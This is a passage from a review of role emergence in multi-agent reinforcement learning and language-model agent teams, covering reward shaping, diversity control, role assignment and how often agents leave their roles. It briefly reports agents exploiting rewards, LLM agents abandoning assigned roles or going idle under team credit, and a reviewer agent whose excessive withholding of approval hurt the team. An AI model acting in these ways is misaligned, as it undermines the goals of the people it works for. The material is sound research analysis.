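| A pool of past evaders | 88.1 | 91.3 | 88.4 |

Performance against a known opponent is easy to forecast because the policies no longer change once training stops, and over 10,000 episodes the sampling error on a figure such as 88.4 per cent is about 0.6 percentage points either way. Performance can be very different against another opponent. Pursuers trained on the hand-written evader caught it 65.2 per cent of the time but caught the evader trained on a pool only 3.5 per cent of the time, mostly because they crashed. The evader trained on hand-written pursuers escaped them in 93.9 per cent of episodes but escaped the best learned pursuers in only 0.3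 per cent.

Gavin and Bronz attribute the first group's failures to overfitting, meaning that the pursuers had adapted too closely to one opponent. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because pursuers trained on a pool were better even at catching the hand-written evader. The pursuers and evader behind the 88.4 per cent in the last column had trained against each other, so that figure does not measure performance against an unfamiliar opponent. The 91.3 per cent is better evidence that training against varied opponents prepares pursuers for new ones.

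An unfamiliar opponent can be easier to face than a familiar one. The evader that Sharma and colleagues trained at the US Army Research Laboratory did far better against hand-written pursuers than against its own training partners. Against the hand-written teams, it moved in tighter circles of two distinct sizes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a trained policy may contain effective behaviour that appears only when conditions change.

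The laboratory also trained prey against three slower predators, then tested them against three faster Interceptors. The prey often coped well, but the results varied widely, and differences in starting positions and speeds explained little of the variation. The more successful prey soon began to circle, which seemed to be triggered by coming close to the centre of the arena. The less successful ones often ran into a corner and doubled back into the predators. An average score would hide this difference in behaviour.

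A designer can reduce the uncertainty by testing a frozen policy against many opponents, including human players such as those who controlled the prey in Tsutsui and colleagues' study. Training a new opponent to beat the policy, as Atif and colleagues did with prey, is a harder test. It still gives only a lower limit on how badly the policy can fail, because training may not find the strongest opponent.

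Nobody can yet predict which of several equilibria a training run will reach. Repeating the training gives an estimate of how often each occurs, but most of these studies used too few runs for that. If left-right and right-left are equally likely, three runs will all reach the same equilibrium one time in four, and five runs one time in 16. A researcher who saw such agreement could easily conclude that the game has only one equilibrium.

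## Ways to steer the roles agents learn

The outcome of a training run is hard to predict, but designers can make some behaviours more likely by using easier training tasks, splitting the reward differently or training against a varied pool of opponents. They can also reward intermediate steps, control how differently teammates act, or build part of a role into the agents. These methods differ in what they guarantee and in whether those guarantees still hold when partners or opponents change.

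### Rewards for getting closer

A predator that scores only on contact earns nothing for the moves that lead up to it, so a designer may want to reward it for approaching. A simple way to do this is to deduct points at every step in proportion to the predator's distance from the prey, but this can change which strategy scores best.

Suppose a predator starts 5 units from a faster prey and has ten steps. It can chase, staying about 2 units behind without ever catching the prey. Or it can wait at a gap, on average 8 units away, until its partner drives the prey into it on the last step for 10 points. If the predator loses 0.2 points per unit of distance at each step, and later rewards count in full, the two strategies score

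chasing: 0 − 0.2 × 2 × 10 = −4

waiting: 10 − 0.2 × 8 × 10 = −6

The penalty has made an unsuccessful chase better than a certain capture. Rewarding the predator for each approach without penalising it for retreating also lets it collect points indefinitely by moving back and forth.

Potential-based shaping avoids both problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

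F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let Φ be −0.2 times the distance to the prey, and 0 once the episode is over. Approaching now earns points and retreating loses them. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) = −Φ(start)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total depends only on where the predator started, which its policy cannot change. Both strategies gain 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, so chasing scores 1 and waiting scores 11.

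Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of bonus leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the proof to several agents. The bonus shifts each agent's return by an amount that does not depend on what any agent does. An agent that could not gain by changing its policy before the bonus was added still cannot, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. According to *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this is true even if only some agents receive the bonus. Lu and colleagues also proved that any other bonus based on the states before and after a move can change the equilibria in some game, though not necessarily in the one the designer is using.

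The same proof implies that shaping cannot remove a reward exploit. If predators get the most reward by tagging a captive prey forever, that remains true after shaping. Mutual avoidance also remains an equilibrium in the penalised capture game. Shaping may still help predators out of a learning trap, because it changes how they learn. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that, in Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. A well-chosen potential gives the predators a better starting point, but the designer has to know enough about the task to choose one.

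*ARMS* (2026) uses a looser condition: a new reward preserves the equilibria if, for each agent, it ranks all possible episodes in the same order as the old one. However, the theorem assumes a world without chance. With chance, an agent's best choice can change even if the ranking doesn't. For example, raising a sure reward from 1 point to 9 keeps it below a reward of 10, but makes it better than an even chance of 10 points or nothing.

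A designer who wants a different equilibrium has to change the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. In the earlier hunt, two predators split the reward, each lost 1.7 points by hunting, and idling was the better choice. If each predator received their combined total instead, each would get 1.6 if both hunted, 1.3 if only one did and 0 if neither did, so hunting would be better whatever the partner did.

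### Setting how differently predators act

In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) controlled how much teammates differ without changing the game's reward. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), uses a measure called System Neural Diversity, which is based on the distance between the actions that two predators' networks output for the same observation. If one network's action is a push of 0.3 to the right and the other's is a push of 0.4 upwards, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The team's diversity D is the average of these distances over all pairs of predators and a large set of observations.

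Many policies put out a spread of possible actions instead of a single one. If predator i's actions have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the distance between two predators' policies is

W = √(|μᵢ − μⱼ|² + |σᵢ − σⱼ|²)

Predators that share one network and have no identifying number have a diversity of zero, even if they approach the prey from opposite sides, because each would act the same way in another's position.

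DiCo builds each predator's policy from a part that all the predators share and a part of its own:

πᵢ(o) = shared(o) + (D* / D̂) · individualᵢ(o)

Here D* is the diversity the designer wants, and D̂ is the current diversity of the individual parts. If D* is 0.6 and D̂ is 0.2, DiCo multiplies the individual parts by 3. The shared part cancels out when two predators are compared, so the team's diversity matches the target. In practice the match is approximate because D̂ is a running estimate. Training can still use every predator's experience to improve the shared part.

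Bettini and colleagues tested DiCo on a version of simple tag with two predators, one prey and two obstacles. The predators shared a reward of 1 point for each step of contact. The prey learned for the first 3 million frames and then stopped. The researchers trained five times at each setting:

| Diversity | Reward | What the predators did |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | Lowest, by a small margin | Both chased |
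| Unconstrained, settling at about 0.3 | Slightly higher | Both chased |
| Set to 0.3 | Same as unconstrained | Both chased |
| Set to 0.6 | Almost double | Ambushed, pinned and blocked the prey |

In one hunt at 0.6, a predator followed the prey round an obstacle while its partner took the longer way round and cut the prey off. In another, the two trapped the prey in a corner. In a third, one predator kept its distance and blocked the way to the top half of the arena, while the other stayed close and scored.

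The unconstrained predators also had individual parts, so their design allowed them to learn this too. Their chasing therefore looks like a learning trap. However, the comparison is weakened because the prey learned alongside the predators before its learning stopped, so different teams may have faced prey of different skill. Bettini and colleagues also illustrate the new strategies with selected hunts and do not count how often each strategy occurred.

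DiCo sets how much the predators' behaviour differs, but not which role each one takes. Ambushing, pinning and blocking all appeared at the same setting. A chaser and a bystander could also differ by 0.6, and only the reward favours a chaser and a blocker over that pair.

### Choosing the amount of diversity

Too much diversity can be as harmful as too little. In a task where two agents travel to separate goals, a diversity target of 1.5 made training unstable because the agents had to act differently even where they should have acted alike. When both agents had the same goal, a diversity target of 1 let only one of them reach it.

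A designer can train a separate team at each of several targets and keep the best one. In *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Jerath (2026) instead adjust the target during a single run, using a method called ADiCo. It moves the target slightly up and down in a regular wave and records the team's average return after each round of training. If returns tend to be higher when the target is higher, ADiCo raises the centre of the wave. Otherwise, it lowers the centre.

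With three agents, the target settled at about 1.2 to 1.3 for three goals, about 0.8 for two and almost zero for one. In a task where the agents balance a load together, the target stayed low, while unconstrained agents became too diverse and failed with the heaviest load. ADiCo matched or beat the best of nine fixed targets, each of which needed its own training run.

Neither task had opponents. Patel and Jerath warn that a learning opponent would also change the team's return, making it harder to tell whether a change in diversity helped. If the prey improved while the diversity target was rising, the team's return could fall and ADiCo could wrongly treat the added diversity as the cause. Training against a prey with a fixed policy would avoid this error.

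Measuring diversity also takes a lot of computation in large teams, since 50 agents form 1,225 pairs. *Graph-SND* (2026) reduces the work by comparing a random tenth of the pairs. With 50 agents, DiCo still kept diversity within 0.6 per cent of the target.

### Defenders and archers

A designer can also build roles into the way training divides credit among teammates. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes*, modified QMIX, which combines the predators' separate value estimates into one for the team. Their version first groups the estimates by role:

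Q(team) = b + Σₖ wₖ · f(bₖ + Σᵢ pᵢₖQᵢ)

Qᵢ is predator i's own estimate, pᵢₖ is its share in role k, and wₖ is that role's weight. The predators' shares in each role add up to 1, f is an increasing function, and b and bₖ are adjustable constants. The designer chooses the number of roles but does not name them. A network calculates each predator's shares from that predator's own observation, so the same network works for teams of any size.

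Some roles bring rewards later than others. Guarding a camp brings no immediate reward but may prevent a loss, while shooting prey brings one at once. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a training term that ties some roles to rewards over a longer period and others to rewards over a shorter one. In a StarCraft battle with nine units, the team learned nothing useful without this term.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on a grid game with camps to protect. If a prey entered a camp, the game ended and the predators lost 5 points. A predator could pick up a defence tool and guard a camp, or pick up arrows and shoot every prey in sight. A team of four first learned from 50 expert demonstrations. The researchers then transferred its networks to a team of eight, which continued training in its own game. Three of the eight ended up guarding the camps while the other five hunted with arrows.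 Ordinary QMIX got stuck on worse strategies.

This is good evidence that a division of labour can carry over to a larger team, but weaker evidence for the role shares themselves, because the new method also had a head start: QMIX cannot transfer its combining network between team sizes. The shares affect only training and do not force a defender to stay in its camp afterwards. Because no share or weight is negative, a rise in one predator's value still cannot lower the team's value, so the method should have the same difficulty as QMIX when the team loses points for lone capture attempts.

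### A learned target and a programmed chase

Studt and Schildbach (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control*, let learning decide where a predator should go but not how it gets there. At each step, the learned policy picks a prey and a point within 10 metres of it:

target = prey's position + r · (cos θ, sin θ)

where r is the distance from the prey and θ (theta) is the direction. A conventional controller then plans the next five steps towards that point, avoiding obstacles and the other predator. It carries out the first step and plans again. This technique is called model predictive control.

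Two predators hunted three faster prey in a round arena with a radius of 20 metres. The prey followed a fixed escape rule, and the predators lost 0.1 points per step until they had caught all three. Studt and Schildbach compared their hybrid with predators that learned to control their own acceleration, with and without a safety filter that corrected dangerous moves. The table gives the share of episodes in which the predators caught every prey, and the average time they took:

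| Arena | Hybrid | Learned movement | Learned movement with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 100%, 65 steps | 99%, 98 steps | 99%, 96 steps |
| Obstacles | 100%, 75 steps | 81%, 195 steps | 93%, 172 steps |
| Obstacles, and a crash ends the episode | 99%, 75 steps | 0.8%, no time reported | 97%, 145 steps |

In the last arena, predators without a controller or filter crashed in 986 of 1,000 episodes, compared with six for each of the other methods. The filter prevented most crashes but left the predators much slower than the hybrid, so safer movement alone does not explain the hybrid's advantage. Choosing a point near a prey is also easier than learning to steer.

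The design makes a bystander less likely because every target lies near some prey, but a predator can still choose whether to chase from behind or head for a point in front. A drawback of the hybrid is that the designer must supply a model of how the predators move, and each predator must solve a planning problem at every step. The controller can also reduce its safety distance when no plan satisfies every requirement, which may explain the few remaining crashes.

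### Goals written in logic

*SLICR* trained predators with different hunting styles, but used them as opponents. The agent it set out to guide was the prey, in a version of the game where the prey should touch exactly one predator at a time. The designer writes this goal as a logical formula, which in simplified form reads

∀ predator strategies ∃ prey strategy: the prey touches exactly one predator and stays inside the arena

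The order of the symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists") matters. Suppose a prey in an enclosure with two exits faces a single predator. For every choice the predator makes, there is a safe exit, but neither exit is safe against every choice. Putting ∀ first allows the prey to adapt to its opponents, while putting ∃ first requires one strategy that works against them all.

During training, SLICR scores how well each stretch of play satisfies the formula and uses the score as the reward. To adapt, the prey also has to recognise which predators it faces. One network summarises the prey's own observations and actions in 32 numbers, and training adjusts it so that other networks can use those numbers to reconstruct what the predators see and do. A filter excludes experience with predators that move at random, because that experience could mislead the prey.

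The adaptive prey made a median of 2,765 single-predator contacts against teams from its training and 2,749 against unfamiliar teams. A prey with one strategy for all opponents made 2,239 and 2,369, respectively. Recognising the predators seems to have helped, although the adaptive prey also had more than twice as many trainable parameters.

The paper tested the prey against two sets of unfamiliar opponents. One was a weaker test because it only put familiar predators into new teams. In the other, a prey trained against predators that pursued directly, intercepted or flanked then faced newly trained predators, including some with a spreading style it had never met. Late in training, it made as many as 500 more contacts per 100 episodes than a prey trained with LIAM, an earlier method for recognising opponents. Against familiar teams, it made up to 200 more.

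These results do not show how much the formula contributed, since SLICR and LIAM differed in several ways. In one soccer task, an ordinary shaped reward did better than the formula against unfamiliar opponents for most of training. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the 32 numbers preserve all the relevant information about the opponents' strategies, which, according to the paper, may be impossible when the prey sees only part of the game.

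### When teammates or opponents change

The methods fix different things, so a new teammate or opponent affects them differently:

| Method | What it fixes | With new teammates or opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Which policies are best responses | The guarantee holds, but trained policies may no longer be best responses |
| DiCo | Average difference between teammates | The difference can change |
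| Learned role assignment | How training divides credit | The larger team needed more training |
| Learned target with a controller | Targets near prey, and programmed movement | The controller works as before, but nobody tested the learned hunting |
| SLICR | What counts as success for the prey | Performance held up against new predators; the prey had no teammates |

DiCo stops adjusting its scaling factor after training, so a new opponent can lead the predators into situations where they differ more or less than the target. Replacing a teammate can cause a bigger problem, because separate training runs can assign the roles in opposite ways, as in the two-exit example. Even if two teams each have a diversity of 0.6, pairing one predator from each may produce two chasers.

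Simulated soccer provides some evidence that diverse roles can survive other changes. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained teams of five with a large, slow goalkeeper, mid-sized defenders and small, fast attackers. They then changed the starting formation and put the players in a random order. With diversity set to 0.2, the players kept their roles. Players with one shared policy had inferred their roles from their starting positions, so they all played the same way after the change. The experiment did not test changes of teammates.

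In another test, all the players had identical bodies. The best diverse team won 50.6 per cent of 10,000 matches against the best team with a shared policy, which it had never met before. The shared-policy team won at most 49.4 per cent, and probably less because matches could end in a draw. This suggests that diversity can help against a new opponent, but the comparison covers only one pair of teams and does not show whether the players kept their roles.

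### What tighter roles rule out

Fixing a role more tightly can exclude a strategy that is better than the planned one. A rule that predators must always approach their prey would have ruled out the best strategies in Yu and Jack's circular food chain, where the learning species did better by not seeking out prey. In general, if C is the set of policies that satisfy a constraint and Π is the set of all policies, then

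best return in C ≤ best return in Π

A constraint therefore can't improve the best possible result, but it can improve the result that training reaches, and the Tag experiment suggests that it did. The unconstrained predators could have learned to ambush or block but settled on chasing. Requiring more diversity ruled out teams that acted too much alike, and the reward almost doubled. Studt and Schildbach's results also suggest this, since the predators that controlled their own movement had more freedom but did worse.

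The Tag experiment required the predators to differ but let them learn how, though, so its result supports only a loose constraint. It does not show that assigning one predator the role of blocker would have worked as well, and in soccer with two players per side, a diversity of 0.5 did worse than 0.2. A tighter design can also exclude useful positions. Studt and Schildbach's predators, for example, could not choose to wait more than 10 metres from every prey, even if that was the best place to block an escape route.

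Researchers can test whether a constraint is still needed by removing it once the predators have learned their roles and continuing to train them against the same frozen prey. If the predators in Tag kept blocking and maintained their higher reward, they would have needed the constraint only to escape the trap. If they switched to another strategy and earned more, the constraint would have been limiting their reward.

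## How far the findings apply to other multi-agent systems

Designers would not need diversity targets or programmed controllers if giving an agent a role settled how it behaved. The experiments with predators and prey suggest a general argument that it does not:

1. The reward and the rules determine how each combination of behaviours scores, and nothing more.
2. Several combinations usually score well.
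3. Which one the agents settle on depends on how training unfolds and which opponents they meet.
4. So the name of a role does not, by itself, predict what an agent will do.

In simple tag, the names of the roles don't determine how the agents behave, because the networks never receive those names. The argument still supports a stronger claim, that an agent's whole assigned role, including its abilities and reward function, does not fully determine the role it enacts. The argument is harder to apply to agents built on language models, because they receive the names of their roles as input.

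### How many behaviours score well

Almost by definition, the reward and the rules fix only the scores, since a Markov game is defined without policies. But strict enough rules can leave only one way to score, as in the grid capture game, where every successful team has to bring two predators to the same prey. The argument therefore depends on whether games usually allow more than one good behaviour.

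If predators have the same abilities and rewards and start at random positions, swapping two predators' policies does not change the team's expected score. A team of three whose members play three different parts can therefore divide those parts in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally good ways, so the assigned role cannot determine which predator becomes the blocker. This follows without any experiment, but only experiments can show whether there will be a blocker at all.

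The published experiments may not be a fair sample, because researchers choose games they expect to be interesting and have more reason to write up surprising results. Suppose agents behave in unintended ways in 5 projects out of 100. If researchers publish all 5 but only one in ten of the other 95, about a third of the published projects will report unintended behaviour. Nobody can calculate the true rate without knowing how many projects went unpublished.

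Selective publication can make divergence from intended roles look more common than it is, but it does not easily explain why behaviour changes in step with its supposed cause. For example, hunting collapsed among Zhao and colleagues' reward-sharing predators as the penalty for moving rose. Unexciting results are also published, such as Atif and colleagues' finding that their predators hardly coordinated. The evidence therefore supports the claim that learned behaviours sometimes diverge from intended roles, for identifiable reasons, but not that they usually do.

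### Whether better training would settle the matter

Another objection is that small networks, short training and weak algorithms cause most of the departures from intended roles. Some cases fit this explanation. The wolves that ran into rocks learned to hunt after more training, and newer methods solve the penalised capture game that QMIX failed to solve.

Both of those were learning traps, which a better algorithm should escape. But better training should make agents find reward exploits more reliably. And if two arrangements score the same, like the two ways of guarding a pair of exits, the reward gives no basis for choosing between them, however good the algorithm is.

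Network size and training length also have no simple effect on learned behaviour. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, agents with larger networks cooperated more in one game and less in another. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared only after about 380 million episodes, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. A proper test would repeat one predator experiment at several network sizes and training lengths, and count the roles the agents enacted each time.

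Variation between runs seems to persist in much larger models. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) studies teams of language-model agents that learn how to organise their collaboration, using GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper warns that the training data and chance can lead to different patterns of collaboration, and it reports three separate runs for each setting. Three runs can reveal variation but are too few to estimate how often each pattern occurs.

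### Roles written in words

A language-model agent usually gets its role from a prompt, a text describing its identity and task. It may receive no reward while working. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) places systems of these agents on a spectrum. At the role-based end, designers give every agent a persona, an objective and a protocol for interacting with the others. At the emergent end, agents start without roles in an open-ended world, and researchers observe what social structure develops.

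The distinction is not absolute, because Van Duijn and colleagues report that role-based systems "regularly display behavior" that nobody designed. In AgentVerse, for example, agents recruit experts, decide together, act and evaluate the result. Some of them volunteered to help others or gave way to criticism, and some behaved destructively. Van Duijn and colleagues give no rate for these behaviours, so "regularly" is their judgement of the literature.

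With language-model agents, it is harder to tell whether a role emerged from interaction or came from the training data. In a simulation called Project Sid, up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft took up occupations such as farmer, miner and guard without a script. The models' training data probably contain many descriptions of these occupations, so the agents may have retrieved the roles instead of inventing them. This problem does not arise when a MADDPG predator learns to block, because the predator is not trained on text.

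For the same reason, a role's name can influence behaviour more than its designer wanted. In a simulated prison, the personalities that researchers assigned to guards and prisoners affected how much antisocial behaviour emerged. Here the role did help to predict behaviour, but that behaviour would be undesirable in a useful agent.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that a model makes an agent's behaviour possible but does not determine it, because the setting and the other agents also shape it. Their claim is close to the general argument about predators, but the paper proposes a research programme and does not test the claim.

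### How often language-model agents leave their roles

Three recent studies measured whether agents kept to named roles. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), customer agents negotiated with seller agents. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used ChatDev, a simulated software company. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer worked on mathematics problems.

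| Study | What counted as leaving the role | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | An agent adopts its partner's role during a conversation | 5 to 70%, depending on the model |
| Zhou and colleagues | An agent oversteps its role at least once in ten turns | 46.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B |
| Yang and colleagues | All three agents give their own final answer in the first cycle | 0% with two models, 12% with a third |

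The rates are not comparable, because a single lapse is enough to count in ChatDev, while a mathematics team counts only if all three members answer for themselves.

#### Customers who talk like sellers

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 66 pairings of customer and seller models in more than 2,500 conversations about car sales, hotel booking and supply-chain purchasing. In one, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers call this echoing. Another language model judged whether an agent had abandoned its role, and its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 91 per cent of a sample of 150.

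The researchers looked for echoing only in conversations that ended in a deal, which were 93 per cent of the total. If they had checked only whether the agents reached a deal, they would have counted every echoing conversation they found as a success. A bystander in simple tag is just as hard to spot from the team's score.

The results give mixed support to the idea that weaker models echo more. GPT-5 had the lowest average echoing rate, but two small Llama models, at 9 and 12 per cent, also echoed less than many larger ones. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations and the others in 37.7 per cent, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The rate also depended heavily on the setting. GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales but only 17 per cent of supply-chain negotiations. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave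 differently.

Explicitly telling the customer agents that they represented only the customer did not solve the problem. Making each agent state its role in every reply reduced the echoing rate to 9 per cent, but that test excluded the Gemini models, one of which had echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations. Comparing the 9 per cent with the overall average therefore overstates the remedy's effect.

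These agents received no training on the negotiations, so neither a badly written reward nor a learning trap in the game can explain the echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training may have emphasised business roles, which would explain why customers echoed more than sellers.

#### Training agents to stay in role

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that better training can reduce departures from assigned roles. In ChatDev, agents playing a chief executive and a chief product officer discuss what software to build, and each sometimes does the other's job. The researchers trained the models on conversations in which both agents had kept to their roles. Over 500 test cases, overstepping fell from 46.4 to 8.4 per cent with Qwen and from 43.4 to 0.2 per cent with Llama.

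The training included a new penalty for behaviour that resembled the other agent's job description. The penalty made little difference to overstepping, since the rates without it were 10.6 and 0.0 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction came from good examples. On another set of software tasks, the trained Qwen agents still overstepped in 15.5 per cent of cases, down from 81.3 per cent.

Keeping to the role improved the work less than these figures might suggest. On that second set of tasks, a combined quality score rose from 0.677 to 0.691 with Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 with Llama. The method trains the role directly, whereas most predators learn only from the points they score. To train predators this way, a designer would need recordings of the intended hunt.

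#### A reviewer that reviewed too much

The mathematics teams are the clearest counterexample to the claim that role names do not predict behaviour. In tests with three models, Yang and colleagues replaced the role instructions with one general prompt for all three agents. The share of first cycles in which every agent gave its own answer rose from 0–12 per cent to 85–98 per cent. Some of the increase occurred because the general prompt asked each agent for its current answer, but the role instructions clearly affected what each agent did.

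This division of labour did not make the first answers more accurate, and it often kept teams from submitting answers, because the third agent had to approve each one and often withheld approval. An evaluator that knew the solution either accepted a submitted answer or returned a hint. When the first answer was wrong, teams with roles using the gemma-4 model submitted 1.27 answers on average and eventually solved 22 per cent of the problems. Teams without roles submitted 3.20 and solved 61 per cent.

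Yang and colleagues then kept the role instructions but submitted the team's answer after every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the share of wrong first answers that the team later corrected rose from 20 to 61 per cent. They ran this test once, with one model, but it is good evidence that the reviewer's reluctance was holding the team back, because the instructions stayed the same.

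The reviewer did roughly what its name suggests, and this made the team perform worse. An agent can therefore perform its intended role and still work against the team's goal. However, a cautious reviewer might have been worth having if every check by the evaluator had required substantial resources.

In another version, the planner had to fill in a form with no space for an answer. The form stopped planners from stating answers but not from working them out. A judging model still classed 7 to 19 per cent of first cycles as having no real division of labour. Between 8 and 17 per cent of the teams' attempts did not finish, because agents repeatedly produced output that broke the format.

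### Which causes could carry over

#### Free riding

Language-model agents could have the same reason to free ride that predators have if training rewarded the team and penalised each agent for its own effort. None of the three studies of named roles used this reward scheme.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest case. It examines ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. Training gives every turn the same credit, based only on the final answer. The reasoning agent became "lazy", often leaving its turn blank or copying the planner. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding its step from the model and checking how much the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence was substantial before training and much smaller afterwards.

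The paper attributes part of the problem to a formula that divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt. Suppose two attempts earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in four. If the turns are otherwise alike, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one, so training pushes twice as hard towards the choice that led to the short attempt. An agent that says nothing useful helps to keep attempts short. This explanation works only when the attempts succeed. The paper says the formula also favours short attempts when both fail, but the same division should then push harder against the short one.

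This looks more like a failure of credit assignment, which also affects predators that share a reward, than free riding. The reasoning agent saves nothing by being idle, and both agents use the same network, so neither has a separate interest to pursue. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. The team's accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell only slightly, from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after it, a difference of three problems.

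Overuse of a shared resource has a closer parallel in GovSim, a simulation that Van Duijn and colleagues describe. Most language models in it failed to sustain a common resource, much as greedy predators eat the last prey. More of them succeeded when a prompt had them reason about what would happen if everybody did the same, but a MADDPG predator can't be prompted this way.

#### Several equilibria

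Groups of language-model agents can also settle on one of several conventions just by interacting with one another, as they did in experiments with Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 that van Duijn and colleagues review. In these experiments, groups could develop a strong collective bias even when their members seemed unbiased, and a committed minority could overturn an established convention.

But language-model agents can use words to settle who guards which exit, which the two predators could not do. One agent can announce that it will take the left, or the designer can write "guard the left exit" in its prompt. Either removes the tie, provided the agents do what they say or are told. Language-model agents may also work better with unfamiliar partners, since they have not spent millions of episodes adapting to one partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, they matched specially trained agents and kept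 their performance with unfamiliar partners, while the trained agents got much worse. In Hanabi, though, a card game that requires players to work out what their partners believe, the specially trained agents were nearly perfect, while the best language model tested, GPT-4-turbo, reached only about half the maximum score.

#### Co-adaptation and learning traps

An arms race requires both sides to keep learning. Language models with fixed weights can react to each other within a conversation, but they start the next one unchanged unless they have memory. Echoing typically began around the eighth turn, so behaviour did shift during conversations, but one agent was imitating the other, not learning to beat it. Evidence of co-adaptation would have to come from agents that train against each other, and none of these four studies of language-model roles trained agents that way.

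The findings on relative overgeneralisation are even harder to apply to pretrained agents, because these agents do not start by acting at random and can tell their partners when they are about to attack. The problem might still occur if agents misunderstood or ignored such messages, but showing this would require separate evidence.

The closest link between the two kinds of system is *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, whose language-model agents learned from rewards in small game worlds and divided the work only under some training arrangements. The paper does not isolate the effect of a role's name. A direct test would put language-model agents in a chase, call one "blocker" and another "chaser", and then swap the names while keeping the abilities, rewards and starting positions the same. If the agents also swapped behaviours, the names would explain the difference between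 them; otherwise, the explanation would lie in the game or in what the agents had learned about each other.
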